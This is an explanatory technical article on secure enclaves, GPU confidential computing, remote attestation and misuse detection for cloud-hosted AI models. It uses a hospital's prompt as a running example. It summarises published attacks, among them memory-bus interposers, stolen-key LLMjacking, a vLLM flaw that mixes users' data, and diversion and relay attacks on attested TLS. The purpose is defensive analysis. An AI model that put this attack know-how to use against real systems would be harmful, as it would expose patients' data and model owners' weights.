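# Secure enclaves for AI workloads and the detection of misuse on cloud model platforms

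## Who can see or misuse an AI model that runs in the cloud

A hosted model platform is a cloud service that runs AI models for customers on machines the cloud company owns. Examples include Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. If a hospital sends patient notes to one of these platforms for a summary, someone at the cloud company, or an intruder on its machines, might read them. Someone who steals the hospital's credentials might run the model for their own purposes at the hospital's expense. The cloud company also has to deal with paying customers who use the model for fraud.

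Two defences address these dangers. Secure enclaves are areas of a computer that the hardware closes off from the people who run it, to guard against people reading data they shouldn't. Misuse detection searches the records of who called which model, and sometimes what they asked, for signs of theft or forbidden use. The two defences overlap little, as the path of a single request shows.

### The path of one request

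The hospital's software sends its prompt over TLS, the encryption protocol that also protects web pages, so an eavesdropper on the network captures only ciphertext. AWS's *Data protection*, a page of the Bedrock documentation, requires TLS 1.2 and recommends 1.3. On an ordinary platform, the encryption ends at a server inside the cloud, which decrypts the request, checks its credential and passes the prompt on. The patient notes are then held as plain text in the memory of a machine the hospital does not own.

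A program called the tokenizer then cuts the text into short fragments, or tokens, and replaces each with a number. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on hiding the tokenizer's behaviour, describes this step as a series of table lookups that run on the main processor and work directly on the raw prompt. Anyone with the same table can turn the numbers back into words, so they don't conceal the prompt.

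The token numbers go to a GPU, the chip that does the heavy arithmetic. Its memory already holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) describes two phases of work on the GPU. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt and builds a working memory of the conversation. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. The working memory, called the key-value cache, stores intermediate results (the "keys" and "values") for every token so far, which the model would otherwise have to recompute for each later token. Because the cache encodes the conversation, it should get the same protection as the text.

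AWS announced in December 2026 that it would run prefill on one kind of chip and decode on another, so the cache must move between them. The cache can also remain after the request ends. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) describe automatic caching of shared prompt openings of 4,096 tokens or more, and a setting, available from January 2027, that lets customers choose how long cached content stays valid.

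The finished answer goes back through the main processor's memory, where software turns it into text, encrypts it and returns it to the hospital. The customer can keep an invocation log, which records individual model calls with or without the text of prompts and answers. The platform may also store prompts and answers. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock keeps them for up to 30 days when customers use Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, and AWS staff may review them. Zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store prompts or answers after it has served the request, is available for other models.

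On Bedrock, AWS copies each model maker's software into accounts that only AWS operates, and AWS states that the makers cannot access the logs or customers' prompts. A hospital using Bedrock relies on AWS not to read its notes, and the model's maker relies on AWS not to leak its weights.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Data can be at rest on a disk, in transit on a network, or in use by a processor. Encryption works well for the first two because disks and networks can store and carry data without decrypting it. But a processor has to compute on the data, and Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that cloud servers need it unencrypted to do anything useful with it, short of using some resource-intensive and esoteric techniques.

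Homomorphic encryption performs calculations on encrypted data, and secure multiparty computation splits a calculation among several computers so that none of them holds all the data. Lee and colleagues consider both too slow for interactive use of language models. Homomorphic encryption also does not, by itself, provide assurance that the machine performed the right calculation.

Ordinary encryption cannot protect data from the cloud company while the data is being processed, because the machine must hold the decryption key and the company controls the machine. Microsoft says its Azure cloud already encrypts data at rest and in transit, and it offers enclaves to protect data in use as well, including from the cloud operator itself.

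### Enclaves and the means of checking them

An enclave's technical name is trusted execution environment. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body within the Linux Foundation, defines it as an environment in which unauthorised parties cannot view or alter the data in use, or alter the code. Unauthorised parties include other applications on the machine, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), system administrators, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone who can touch the hardware. The processor enforces these restrictions by encrypting the enclave's memory and refusing access to all other software. The protection has to start in hardware because a breach in any layer of a computer can undermine the layers above it.

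The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to make an attack by the machine's owner not "economically or logically viable", but not impossible. It expects enclaves to resist someone who monitors the memory bus or plugs in an attack device, but not someone who scrapes open the chip or tampers with it during manufacture. An operator can also switch the machine off at any time. Enclaves can also leak information through side channels, which are indirect traces such as timing or power use. For example, an enclave hides the contents of memory but not necessarily which addresses a program accesses. A tokenizer accesses different addresses for different prompts, so the pattern can reveal information about a prompt.

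A confidential virtual machine is an enclave that holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system and applications. Older enclaves such as Intel SGX protected a single program and slowed down when it needed a lot of memory. The newer designs, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, avoid this slowdown and can support several terabytes of memory, according to Lee and colleagues. A large model also needs the GPU, which is outside the processor's protection. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, including the H100 and B200, therefore have a confidential mode that extends the enclave from the processor to the GPU. Encryption protects the traffic between the two chips. Security analyses usually treat the GPU's memory as safe because it is in the same package as the GPU.

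A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into an enclave. The hash serves as a fixed-length fingerprint. If one byte of the software changes, the fingerprint changes, and nobody can feasibly construct a different program with the same one. A customer who knows the fingerprint of the approved software can compare it with that of the running software. A match shows only that the two are identical. A program that copies every prompt to a file also has a valid measurement, so somebody still has to read the code and decide whether it deserves trust.

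Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of the measurement, which lets a remote party check what is running before sending any secrets. The hardware signs with an attestation key, a secret key inside the chip that the manufacturer vouches for. Often, a key service releases the key that decrypts the weights or the patient notes only after the enclave's attestation has passed. This protection depends on keeping the attestation key secret, because anyone who extracts it can forge attestations for an unprotected machine. Schneier describes this arrangement as separating who runs the chip, who secures the chip and who controls the data. The customer no longer has to trust the cloud company with the data, but does have to trust the processor's maker.

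### Ready-made models and models the customer deploys

Some hosted platforms offer models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The customer picks a model from a catalogue, sends prompts and receives answers, but has no access to the weights and does not choose the machine. Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's service for OpenAI models and the model catalogue that Google long sold as Vertex AI all work this way. Only the operator of such a service can put the model inside an enclave.

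Other services let customers deploy their own models. AWS's *What is Amazon SageMaker AI?* describes a service for building, training and deploying models on infrastructure that AWS manages, and Azure Machine Learning is Microsoft's counterpart. Customers write code in notebooks, which are interactive documents whose code runs on a rented machine, and start training jobs that may occupy many GPUs. More of the customer's property is at risk on these services, because the customer owns the training data and the finished weights. Customers also have more settings to get wrong. Nuth (2026), in *Securing AI Workloads in AWS*, reports that 91% of organisations using SageMaker had at least one notebook with root access, meaning full administrator rights. The figure comes from Nuth's employer, the security company Tenable, which sells a product to address this problem. An intruder who gets into an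 account on one of these services can run their own programs on the rented GPUs as well as call somebody else's model.

The product names change often enough to confuse anyone who reads older security reports:

- Microsoft introduced Azure AI Studio in November 2023, renamed it Azure AI Foundry a year later and Microsoft Foundry in November 2025, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). The OpenAI service within it now goes by Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI in Foundry Models* label.
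- Google folded Vertex AI into the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform on 22 April 2026. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform overview* counts more than 200 models there.
- Amazon SageMaker became Amazon SageMaker AI on 3 December 2024. The shorter name now belongs to a wider data and analytics family that includes Bedrock, while the old "sagemaker" label survives in web addresses and permission policies.

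Brand names no longer distinguish the two kinds of service either. Microsoft sells ready-made models through Foundry, but *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) also announces a preview in which customers write their own training procedure and Microsoft runs the GPUs. Google's platform likewise combines a model catalogue with notebooks and tuning.

### Keys, roles and the bill

A customer's program gains access to a model by attaching an access key, a secret string, to each request. The service checks the key but cannot directly verify who sent it. Each key is tied to a set of permissions, which cloud companies usually organise into roles. A role might allow a program to call models but not to change the account's settings. AWS manages permissions through its Identity and Access Management system (IAM), and Microsoft calls its version role-based access control. AWS advises customers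 to give each user only the permissions the job requires, and makes customers responsible for protecting their own credentials. However, once someone has enabled a Bedrock model from AWS's marketplace, other users in the account can call it without the marketplace permission needed to enable it.

Platforms usually charge for ready-made models by the token, with separate prices for input and output, and for customer-deployed models by machine time. They bill the account that owns the key, whoever made the call, so a stolen key has resale value. Using stolen credentials to run AI models at the account owner's expense is called LLMjacking.

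### Five adversaries and two defences

The dangers so far come from five sorts of people. The table sets each against the two defences.

| Adversary | What an enclave does | What misuse detection does |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud insider who controls the host machine | Keeps the contents of memory unreadable | Nothing, because reading memory creates no model call to record |
| Another tenant on the same hardware | Adds protection if the hypervisor fails; side channels may remain | Very little |
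| Someone with physical access | Stops simple probing; specialised devices have defeated it | Nothing |
| Holder of a stolen key | Nothing, and it hides the thief's prompts as well | Can notice use unlike the owner's |
| Paying customer with forbidden aims | Nothing, and it hides this customer's prompts as well | Can screen prompts and answers, if the operator can read them |

Even if a platform runs entirely inside enclaves, the hardware cannot distinguish a key's rightful owner from a thief who copied the key out of a public file. The thief's program requests an attestation and receives a genuine one, because the machine is running the approved software. The prompt travels in encrypted form, the service finds the key valid, and the model answers. The enclave's guarantees all hold, and they protect the thief as they would the owner. Nuth makes a similar point about tools that scan an account's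 settings, because a data scientist testing prompts and an attacker with the same key both hold valid credentials and call the same API. They differ in their behaviour, such as how much they call, when, from where and which models they choose. Detecting that difference requires records, and Bedrock's invocation log is off until the customer turns it on.

The hospital's logs will not show a cloud administrator copying a virtual machine's memory through the hypervisor. CloudTrail, the AWS logging service, records API calls and user activity, but this kind of copying makes no API call in the hospital's account. The cloud company may well keep separate records of what its staff do, but the hospital cannot inspect them, and an intruder with full control of the host might be able to suppress them. The data therefore has to be unreadable to anyone who controls the host.

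Physical access is the least settled threat in the table. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts bus monitoring among the attacks an enclave should withstand, but the TEE.fail attack showed in 2025 that an interposer, a device fitted between a memory module and the motherboard, could defeat the latest enclaves from all three major chipmakers. The attack also required control of the operating system's kernel. Schneier rejects the excuse that physical access is an unfair test, because enclaves are meant to protect against the party that has it.

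A paying customer who misuses a model is harder to detect than a thief with a stolen key, because the customer's key is their own and the volume and timing of their calls may look like those of any other business. Often only the content of the calls reveals their purpose. Platform operators therefore screen customers' use for breaches of the rules, a practice called abuse monitoring. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" model with exceptions. For most OpenAI models, Bedrock retains the traffic that an automated classifier has flagged, and for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 it retains all traffic, in both cases for up to 30 days. These checks need readable prompts, which an enclave is designed to hide from the operator.

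## How an enclave protects a model call and a training run

Suppose the hospital wants a commercial model to summarize its notes, a separate company owns the model's weights, and both rely on a cloud provider's machines. The cloud provider could read the notes or copy the weights. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes two more risks. The model owner might keep the hospital's notes, and the cloud provider has to run code it did not write, which might break out of its virtual machine and take over the host.

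Most accounts of how enclaves address these fears come from chipmakers, or from researchers who pieced the designs together from public documents. These accounts describe what the designers intended but cannot show that the protection holds. For example, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, list resistance to interposers on the memory bus among NVIDIA's goals, although the TEE.fail attack used such a device. Their white paper ends by disclaiming all warranties. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied the H100 from outside NVIDIA and found most of the relevant components closed. They had to intercept traffic between NVIDIA's software and the GPU to infer what each part does. Some points stayed unclear, such as which security processor on the chip handles attestation, because an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's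 patents name different ones.

### From one program to a whole virtual machine

Intel SGX keeps the amount of trusted code small by leaving the operating system outside the enclave. However, *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that slow performance, complicated development and limited compatibility with existing software hindered its adoption. Software for language models is particularly ill-suited to SGX. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts 2.4 million lines of code in PyTorch, a library on which many models run, and 244 separate libraries that vLLM, a popular program for serving models, loads when it runs.

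NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode, which large models need, works only alongside a confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine holds the operating system, the serving program and the driver that controls the GPU. Customers can move all of this software into the enclave without rewriting their applications.

*Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) explains how Intel's version works. Intel-signed software called the TDX module runs in a special processor mode and manages the confidential virtual machines. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time to each virtual machine, but it has to go through the module to build, start or remove one. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key that only the processor can access. Data stays in plain text inside the processor package and is encrypted on its way out to main memory. When the processor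 switches from one virtual machine to other work, the module saves the contents of the machine's registers in protected memory and clears or isolates any remaining data so that the hypervisor cannot read it.

AMD reached a similar design over three generations. The original SEV encrypted a virtual machine's memory with keys managed by a small security processor on the chip, but did not protect the contents of the CPU's registers when control passed to the hypervisor. SEV-ES added that protection. Even without being able to read the encrypted memory, a hypervisor could still corrupt it, restore an old copy or swap one page for another. SEV-SNP counters this with a table that records the owner of each page. Nertney and Mandakolathur therefore recommend SEV-SNP for use with NVIDIA's GPUs.

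The drawback of the larger enclave is that the customer has to trust everything in it. For TDX, Cheng and colleagues say the customer must trust its own operating system and applications, Intel's processors, Intel's signed modules and the Intel service that supplies certificates. Intel publishes the source code of the TDX module, but customers still have to trust that Intel compiled the signed version from that source.

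### A confidential call, step by step

Protection begins when the cloud's machine starts, long before the hospital sends a prompt. In secure boot, the GPU runs only firmware (its built-in software) signed by NVIDIA. Measured boot instead records whatever loads so that somebody else can judge it later. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust in confidential virtual machines, describes how TDX does this. Before the virtual machine starts, the TDX module stores a measurement of its initial configuration and firmware. Four more registers record what happens afterwards. Software can extend these registers but cannot overwrite them, because each new value is a hash of the old value and the new measurement. A program therefore cannot erase the record of what loaded before it.

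The processor then has to attest to the measurements. The virtual machine requests a report from the TDX module, which includes a code showing that the report came from the same processor. It passes the report to the quoting enclave, a small SGX enclave elsewhere on the host, so TDX still depends on the older SGX technology. The quoting enclave checks the code and signs the report with its attestation key, producing a quote. A chain of certificates connects this key to Intel's certificate authority, so an outside party can confirm that the signature came from a genuine Intel processor. On AMD machines, the security processor produces and signs the report itself.

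The GPU needs its own attestation because the processor's quote does not cover the GPU's firmware. First, the driver in the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a shared secret while sending only public messages. Gu and colleagues found that the two sides derive separate keys from this secret for different kinds of traffic. The virtual machine then sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used once, and the GPU returns a signed report that includes it. The nonce stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.

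The GPU creates the attestation key for this signature when it boots, and certifies it with an identity key that NVIDIA fused into the chip. A verifier checks the certificates, uses an NVIDIA service to check whether any have been revoked, and downloads the measurements NVIDIA expects for that version of the driver and firmware. If the reported measurements match, the GPU passes. In the sequence Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, programs can run on the GPU only after this step.

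Up to this point the virtual machine holds nothing secret. The model owner's weights sit on the cloud's disk as ciphertext, and the key is with a key broker, a service outside the cloud's control that performs key release. NVIDIA sets out the exchange in seven steps:

1. An agent inside the virtual machine contacts the broker.
2. The agent sends the evidence from the processor and the GPU.
3. The broker forwards the evidence to an attestation service.
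4. The attestation service compares it with known-good measurements and the owner's policy, and may refer parts of it to NVIDIA or Intel.
5. If the evidence passes, the broker returns a token.
6. The agent presents the token, and the broker fetches the decryption key and delivers it into the virtual machine.
7. The serving program decrypts the weights in protected memory.

According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at startup. The broker therefore decides whether to release the key based on the software present at that moment. If an attacker later exploits a bug in the serving program, the key is already inside the enclave.

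The measurement may also cover less than the model owner expects. Cloud customers often package programs as containers and use Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines, to start them when needed. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that a launch measurement covers only what the virtual machine contains at launch. Two different containers that start later on the same virtual machine have the same attestation, so a broker that relied on it would give either of them the key to the weights. Confidential AI, which sells enclave services, therefore ties the key to a particular container image and the arguments it starts with. The same image with different arguments gets the encrypted weights but no key. NVIDIA's architecture instead gives each pod, the small group of containers that Kubernetes starts together,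 its own virtual machine.

The hospital can now connect. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré describe a prototype of this connection that they built at Stanford with an AMD processor and an H100. The client generates a fresh pair of keys for each session and uses them to agree on a shared secret with the enclave. Before it sends any data, it requests attestations from both chips and compares the measurement of the virtual machine with a published value. The client must also check that it is connected to the same machine that produced the attestation, and formal analysis has found flaws in this step. The client then encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The encrypted connection would ordinarily end at the cloud's servers, but here they only pass ciphertext along. Because each session has fresh keys, someone who later steals a long-term key still cannot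 read old conversations.

Inside the virtual machine, the tokenizer turns the prompt into numbers, and the driver encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, which is shared memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the data, decrypts it and checks an authentication tag to detect any changes. The driver and the GPU also each keep a count of the messages. If the host resends an old message, the counts no longer match and decryption fails.

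Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU has to hold code and data in its memory in plain text to work on them. This contradicts Asad and Grunseid (2026), who write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that weights remain encrypted there. Barriers around the memory protect the code and data. Confidential mode also switches off performance counters and a debugging port, and limits the server's remote-management controller to basic information about the card's health.

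The answer returns the same way. The GPU encrypts its output and places it in the bounce buffer, the virtual machine decrypts it and turns it into text, and the serving program encrypts the text under the key it shares with the hospital. Biderman and colleagues ran their demonstration on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the virtual machine contained closed-source code. They acknowledge that this required trusting Azure, even though the design aims to make trust in the cloud unnecessary. To avoid relying on that trust, a customer would have to inspect the code or bring their own.

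### What the hospital, the model owner and the cloud must trust

The hospital and the model owner both have to trust the chipmakers and the serving program. The model owner usually writes the program and may want to keep its code private, but the hospital needs to read the code or rely on an auditor who has read it.

If the program runs as agreed, the model owner learns very little about the patients. The broker's records show when machines requested the key and how many did, and the program may report token counts for billing. The hospital gets the answers and learns whatever they reveal about the model, but it never holds the weights.

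The cloud operator does not need to trust either of them much, because the virtual machine still confines the code inside it. The operator can no longer inspect that code, but it can still see which customer connects, when, how large the encrypted messages are and how hard the GPU is working. From these it could estimate how many notes the hospital processes and roughly how long they are. Cheng and colleagues place analysis of timing and power use outside TDX's threat model, so a determined operator may be able to learn more.

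An enclave also does not protect customers of the same model from one another. Serving programs handle many requests at once to keep the GPU busy. Shi and colleagues exploited a known flaw in one such program, vLLM, to replace the function that tracks which memory belongs to which request. When they then sent greetings from two simulated users, Alice and Bob, at the same moment, both received a reply addressed to Alice. If two hospitals shared a serving program with this flaw, an attacker could leak one hospital's notes into the other's answers even if the whole program ran inside an enclave.

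The proposed remedy, GIFT-CC, moves the serving program, vLLM, out of the enclave. Each user's device tokenizes the text and encrypts the tokens with that user's own key, so vLLM can schedule the work but cannot read it. A monitor of about 5,600 lines of code runs inside the enclave. It decrypts data just before it goes to the GPU, tracks whose data occupies which part of the GPU's memory, and blocks operations that would mix two users' data. Customers therefore have much less code to trust than vLLM's 146,000 lines, although GIFT-CC still does not cover side-channel attacks.

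### Which links each GPU generation encrypts

Many models are too large for one GPU. Once several GPUs share the work, data crosses four boundaries that need encryption:

- **Processor memory** holds the prompt, the answer and the serving program. The Intel or AMD processor encrypts it.
- **Bulk copies** carry weights, inputs and outputs between the processor and the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection for such devices.
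- **The command channel** carries the processor's instructions to the GPU.
- **GPU-to-GPU links** carry intermediate results. NVIDIA's version is called NVLink.

The table shows what NVIDIA's documents and the studies by Gu and colleagues and by Asad and Grunseid report for each generation.

| Configuration | Processor memory | Bulk copies | Command channel | GPU-to-GPU links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
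| Hopper, one GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted | None in use |
| Hopper, eight GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted, by a general statement about processor-GPU traffic | Plain text |
| Blackwell B200 and B300, up to eight GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, 72 GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |

Hopper's eight-GPU mode, which NVIDIA calls Protected PCIe, does not encrypt NVLink traffic between the GPUs. NVIDIA said in its announcement that it left out the encryption to improve performance. The mode assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches between them to a single virtual machine, and the attestation also covers the switches, so no other tenant can use the links. Someone who physically tapped the links could read the intermediate results in plain text.

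Blackwell closes this gap, but encrypted NVLink was advertised before it was available. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one participant cites a product brief that already listed the feature. Another then created a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs and found that NVLink did not appear. Someone replied that a later release would support it, and a user eventually confirmed that eight B200s worked with version 590 of the driver.

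Asad and Grunseid, whose company also sells enclave services, offer some evidence that the encryption is in use on Blackwell. They monitored the decryption routine while 8.25 GiB of data moved from a B200 to the processor, and recorded 17,505 calls that handled 8.44 GiB. This shows that the software decrypts the bulk copies, but it doesn't rule out other ways for an attacker to get at the data, and they state that they did not audit security.

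The Vera Rubin NVL72 is the newest of these systems. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA announced it at the CES trade show in 2026 and that it encrypts every bus. NVIDIA describes it as one security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 processors in a single rack. Both descriptions follow NVIDIA's account, so the evidence for the last row of the table is weaker than the evidence for the Blackwell row.

A newer standard called TDISP could eliminate the bounce buffer. It lets a confidential virtual machine accept a device as trusted and then give it access to the machine's private memory over an encrypted link. Nertney and Mandakolathur list it as an option for Blackwell with compatible processors and software. A year later, Asad and Grunseid found that the necessary hardware and driver support had still not shipped for the system they tested.

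### Training inside an enclave

A confidential training run uses the same boot process, attestation and key release as a model call, but it has more secrets to protect and they have to last longer. The data owner encrypts, or seals, the dataset before uploading it and gives the key to a broker. The virtual machine receives the key after attestation and decrypts the records in its own memory as the training program reads them. It also encrypts anything it writes to disk. According to Gu and colleagues, the usual practice is to encrypt the data inside private memory, with a tool such as Linux's LUKS, before any storage device can reach it.

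Long training runs also save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model that let the program resume after a failure. A late checkpoint may be nearly as valuable as the finished weights. The keys that protect an enclave's memory cannot protect a checkpoint, because the hardware destroys them when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. Confidential AI describes the same problem for any data that has to survive a restart. The solution is a long-lived key that the broker releases to each replacement machine once that machine has proved it runs the same code. Encryption alone does not show whether a checkpoint is the latest one, so a dishonest operator could return an older encrypted file undetected unless the owner records the current version somewhere the operator cannot alter.

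Enclaves also let several owners pool data they would not show one another. Suppose three hospitals want to train a model on all their records. They agree on the training program, and each computes the program's measurement from the source code. Each hospital then encrypts its records under its own key and configures its own broker to release that key only to an enclave with the agreed measurement. If one hospital secretly changes the program to copy out the others' records, the measurement changes and the other two brokers withhold their keys.

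This arrangement works only if the measurement covers the training program as well as the virtual machine around it, the same difficulty that containers cause in key release. The hospitals also have to agree on what may leave the enclave. A model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them to later users, and the enclave does not prevent this.

Asad and Grunseid provide direct evidence that confidential training works on a single machine. They trained two models, of 41 billion and about 43 billion parameters, on eight B200s, with some loss of speed. Runs that span many machines are harder. In an ordinary cluster, a network card reads the GPU's memory directly and sends the contents to a GPU in another machine, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to go from the GPU to its machine's processor, across the network to the other machine's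 processor, and then to the other GPU. The first and last steps use the slow encrypted path through the bounce buffer.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead of this detour. They expect the same obstacle to affect services that run prefill and decode on separate machines, since the key-value cache would have to take the detour too. The Vera Rubin NVL72 raises the number of GPUs that can work together without the detour from 8 to 72, but the largest training runs use many racks and would still need it. The direct path could return if TDISP is extended to network cards as well as GPUs. Each machine also has to attest before it joins the run, including any that replaces a failed machine partway through.

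### EnclaveX

Schambach and colleagues propose EnclaveX to address a weakness in confidential virtual machines managed by Kubernetes. A Kubernetes administrator can run "kubectl exec" to open a session inside a running container. The session gives the administrator full rights within the confidential virtual machine, where the patient notes are in plain text. Memory encryption does not protect the notes from someone with access inside the machine.

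EnclaveX adds an inner layer around the AI program. It builds on SCONE, a framework for running unmodified programs in enclaves, and Scontain, the company behind SCONE, employs two of the people who designed EnclaveX. A configuration and attestation service runs in an enclave of its own, holds the secrets and decides who gets them. A module in the virtual machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, measures programs as they run. The whole process goes as follows:

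1. The user writes a policy that lists the acceptable measurements and the secrets each program may receive. The user attests the configuration service and uploads the policy.
2. When the cloud creates a confidential virtual machine, the user attests the service again and adds that machine's identifier to the policy.
3. The virtual machine boots and measures each layer, including the kernel module. The module then requests an attestation from the GPU.
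4. The virtual machine sends both attestations to the configuration service. If they satisfy the policy, the service issues a signing key and marks the machine as attested, so that no copy can claim the same identity.
5. The kernel module hashes the AI program, signs the hash and sends it to the service.
6. The service checks the hash and releases the decryption keys to that program.

An administrator who opens a session in the virtual machine still does not receive the keys, because the service gives them only to the measured program. EnclaveX also disables the kernel's memory-dump functions, which would otherwise let the administrator copy the keys from the program's memory.

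However, this inner barrier is software. SCONE runs here in a mode that adds no memory encryption of its own, so a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel could expose the program. Earlier systems built an inner enclave using privilege levels that AMD's hardware enforces inside a virtual machine. EnclaveX avoids these privilege levels so that it can also run on Intel and Arm processors. The design does not address side channels or denial of service.

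Schambach and colleagues tested EnclaveX with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on one H200 GPU in a TDX virtual machine. The inner layer caused no measurable slowdown compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine. Attesting the virtual machine and the GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, and attesting the program added about 0.015 seconds.

The security evidence is weaker. Schambach and colleagues state that they verified the full attestation chain, but their Intel system was a pre-production model whose quotes Intel's library could not verify, so they skipped that check. They also skipped GPU measurements that the verifier did not recognise, and installed the module's signing key by hand. They timed the inner attestation with a program that did nothing except exit. They present EnclaveX as protection for training and fine-tuning too, but tested only inference.

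## Formal analysis of remote attestation

Before a hospital sends its notes, its software checks an attestation and opens an encrypted connection. Even when both steps succeed, the notes can reach the wrong machine if the attestation came from one computer and the connection ends at another. Ordinary testing may miss this, because testers try only the attacks they think of. A formal analysis covers every message an attacker could send, within a simplified model of the protocol.

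The analyst writes the protocol as a set of rules for what each party sends, checks and accepts, and assumes an attacker who controls the network and can read, block, alter, replay or invent messages. Most research on attestation uses symbolic models, which treat the cryptography as perfect, so the attacker can forge a signature only by obtaining the key. The analyst states a property as a logical formula, and a program such as ProVerif tries to prove that the attacker can never violate it. If the property fails, the program usually returns a counterexample, a sequence of messages that amounts to an attack. The analyst can also give the attacker extra secrets, such as a stolen key, to find out which properties still hold.

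### What attestation has to guarantee

The hospital needs four things from attestation. The evidence must be authentic, meaning that genuine hardware signed it and nobody altered it. It must be fresh, so nobody can replay an old report. Whatever the hospital sends after the check must stay secret. Finally, the evidence must be bound to the connection, so that the same machine produces the report and receives the notes.

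Sardar (2024), of TU Dresden, summarised earlier proofs about Intel TDX and Arm CCA, Arm's enclave design. TDX failed on integrity, freshness, confidentiality and authentication under the assumption that only the components on Intel's list could be trusted. The first three properties held with a different list that the researchers proposed. Authentication failed in every case for both TDX and CCA, which matters because attestation identifies the software on a machine, but the client also needs to know whose machine it is.

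TLS already authenticates servers, so engineers combined it with remote attestation to make attested TLS. In an ordinary TLS 1.3 handshake, the client and server exchange Diffie-Hellman messages to compute a shared secret, from which they derive handshake keys that encrypt the rest of the negotiation. The server sends a certificate that names it, and it signs the exchange with the matching private key. Both sides then derive application keys, which encrypt the patient notes.

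The evidence can enter before, during or after this handshake. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) describes Intel's RA-TLS design, which puts evidence prepared in advance inside the certificate to minimise changes to TLS software. A later draft protocol at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet protocols, generates the evidence during the handshake so that it can include a fresh nonce from the client.

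### Diversion attacks

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that both designs lose the server authentication that ordinary TLS provides. Both send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate, so the client verifies the software but not the server's identity. An attacker on the network can divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in an enclave. Sardar had told the IETF's TLS group in February 2025 that server authentication fails even if attestation works perfectly.

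An attacker gains little by diverting a connection to a healthy enclave, because that enclave protects the notes too. To read them, the attacker must also control a compromised machine that can still produce acceptable evidence, for instance with an extracted attestation key. This machine can be anywhere, and a single one endangers every connection that accepts the same software. With ordinary server authentication, the attacker would need the intended server's private key as well.

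*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that machines also prove which organisation owns them. It treats diversion as a threat only when the destination is a machine open to physical attack, and assumes that a trustworthy organisation can prevent such attacks. The proposal would help a hospital worried about diversion to a stranger's computer, but would do less for one worried about its own cloud provider's staff.

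### Relay attacks and the seven binding methods

*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) examines relay attacks on attestation during the handshake, starting from a model in which the diversion problem was already fixed. In a relay attack, the attacker obtains evidence from a genuine enclave and presents it to the client as their own. The client accepts the evidence and encrypts its data to the attacker.

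Signed evidence contains a field called report data, which the enclave can fill with any value. Designers try to bind the evidence to the connection by putting something from the handshake there. The researchers tested seven choices against this property:

∀ ev, x, y: Client(ev, x) ∧ Server(ev, y) → x = y

If the server produces a piece of evidence on a connection with secret *y*, and the client accepts it on a connection with secret *x*, then *x* and *y* must be the same. Level 1 requires this for the Diffie-Hellman shared secret, level 2 for the client's handshake key, and level 3 for the client's application key. Each level implies the ones below it. Only level 3 covers the key that encrypts the data the client sends.

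The table combines the results with the list of users in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a technical account that Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) submitted to the IETF. The early exporter is a value computed from the client's first message.

| Value in the report data | Highest level reached | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | None | Meta's Private Processing, earlier specification |
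| Client's attestation nonce | None | No named product |
| Early exporter | 1 | No named product |
| Server's public key | None | No named product |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | 1 | No named product |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | None | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | 1 | A 2024 IETF draft |

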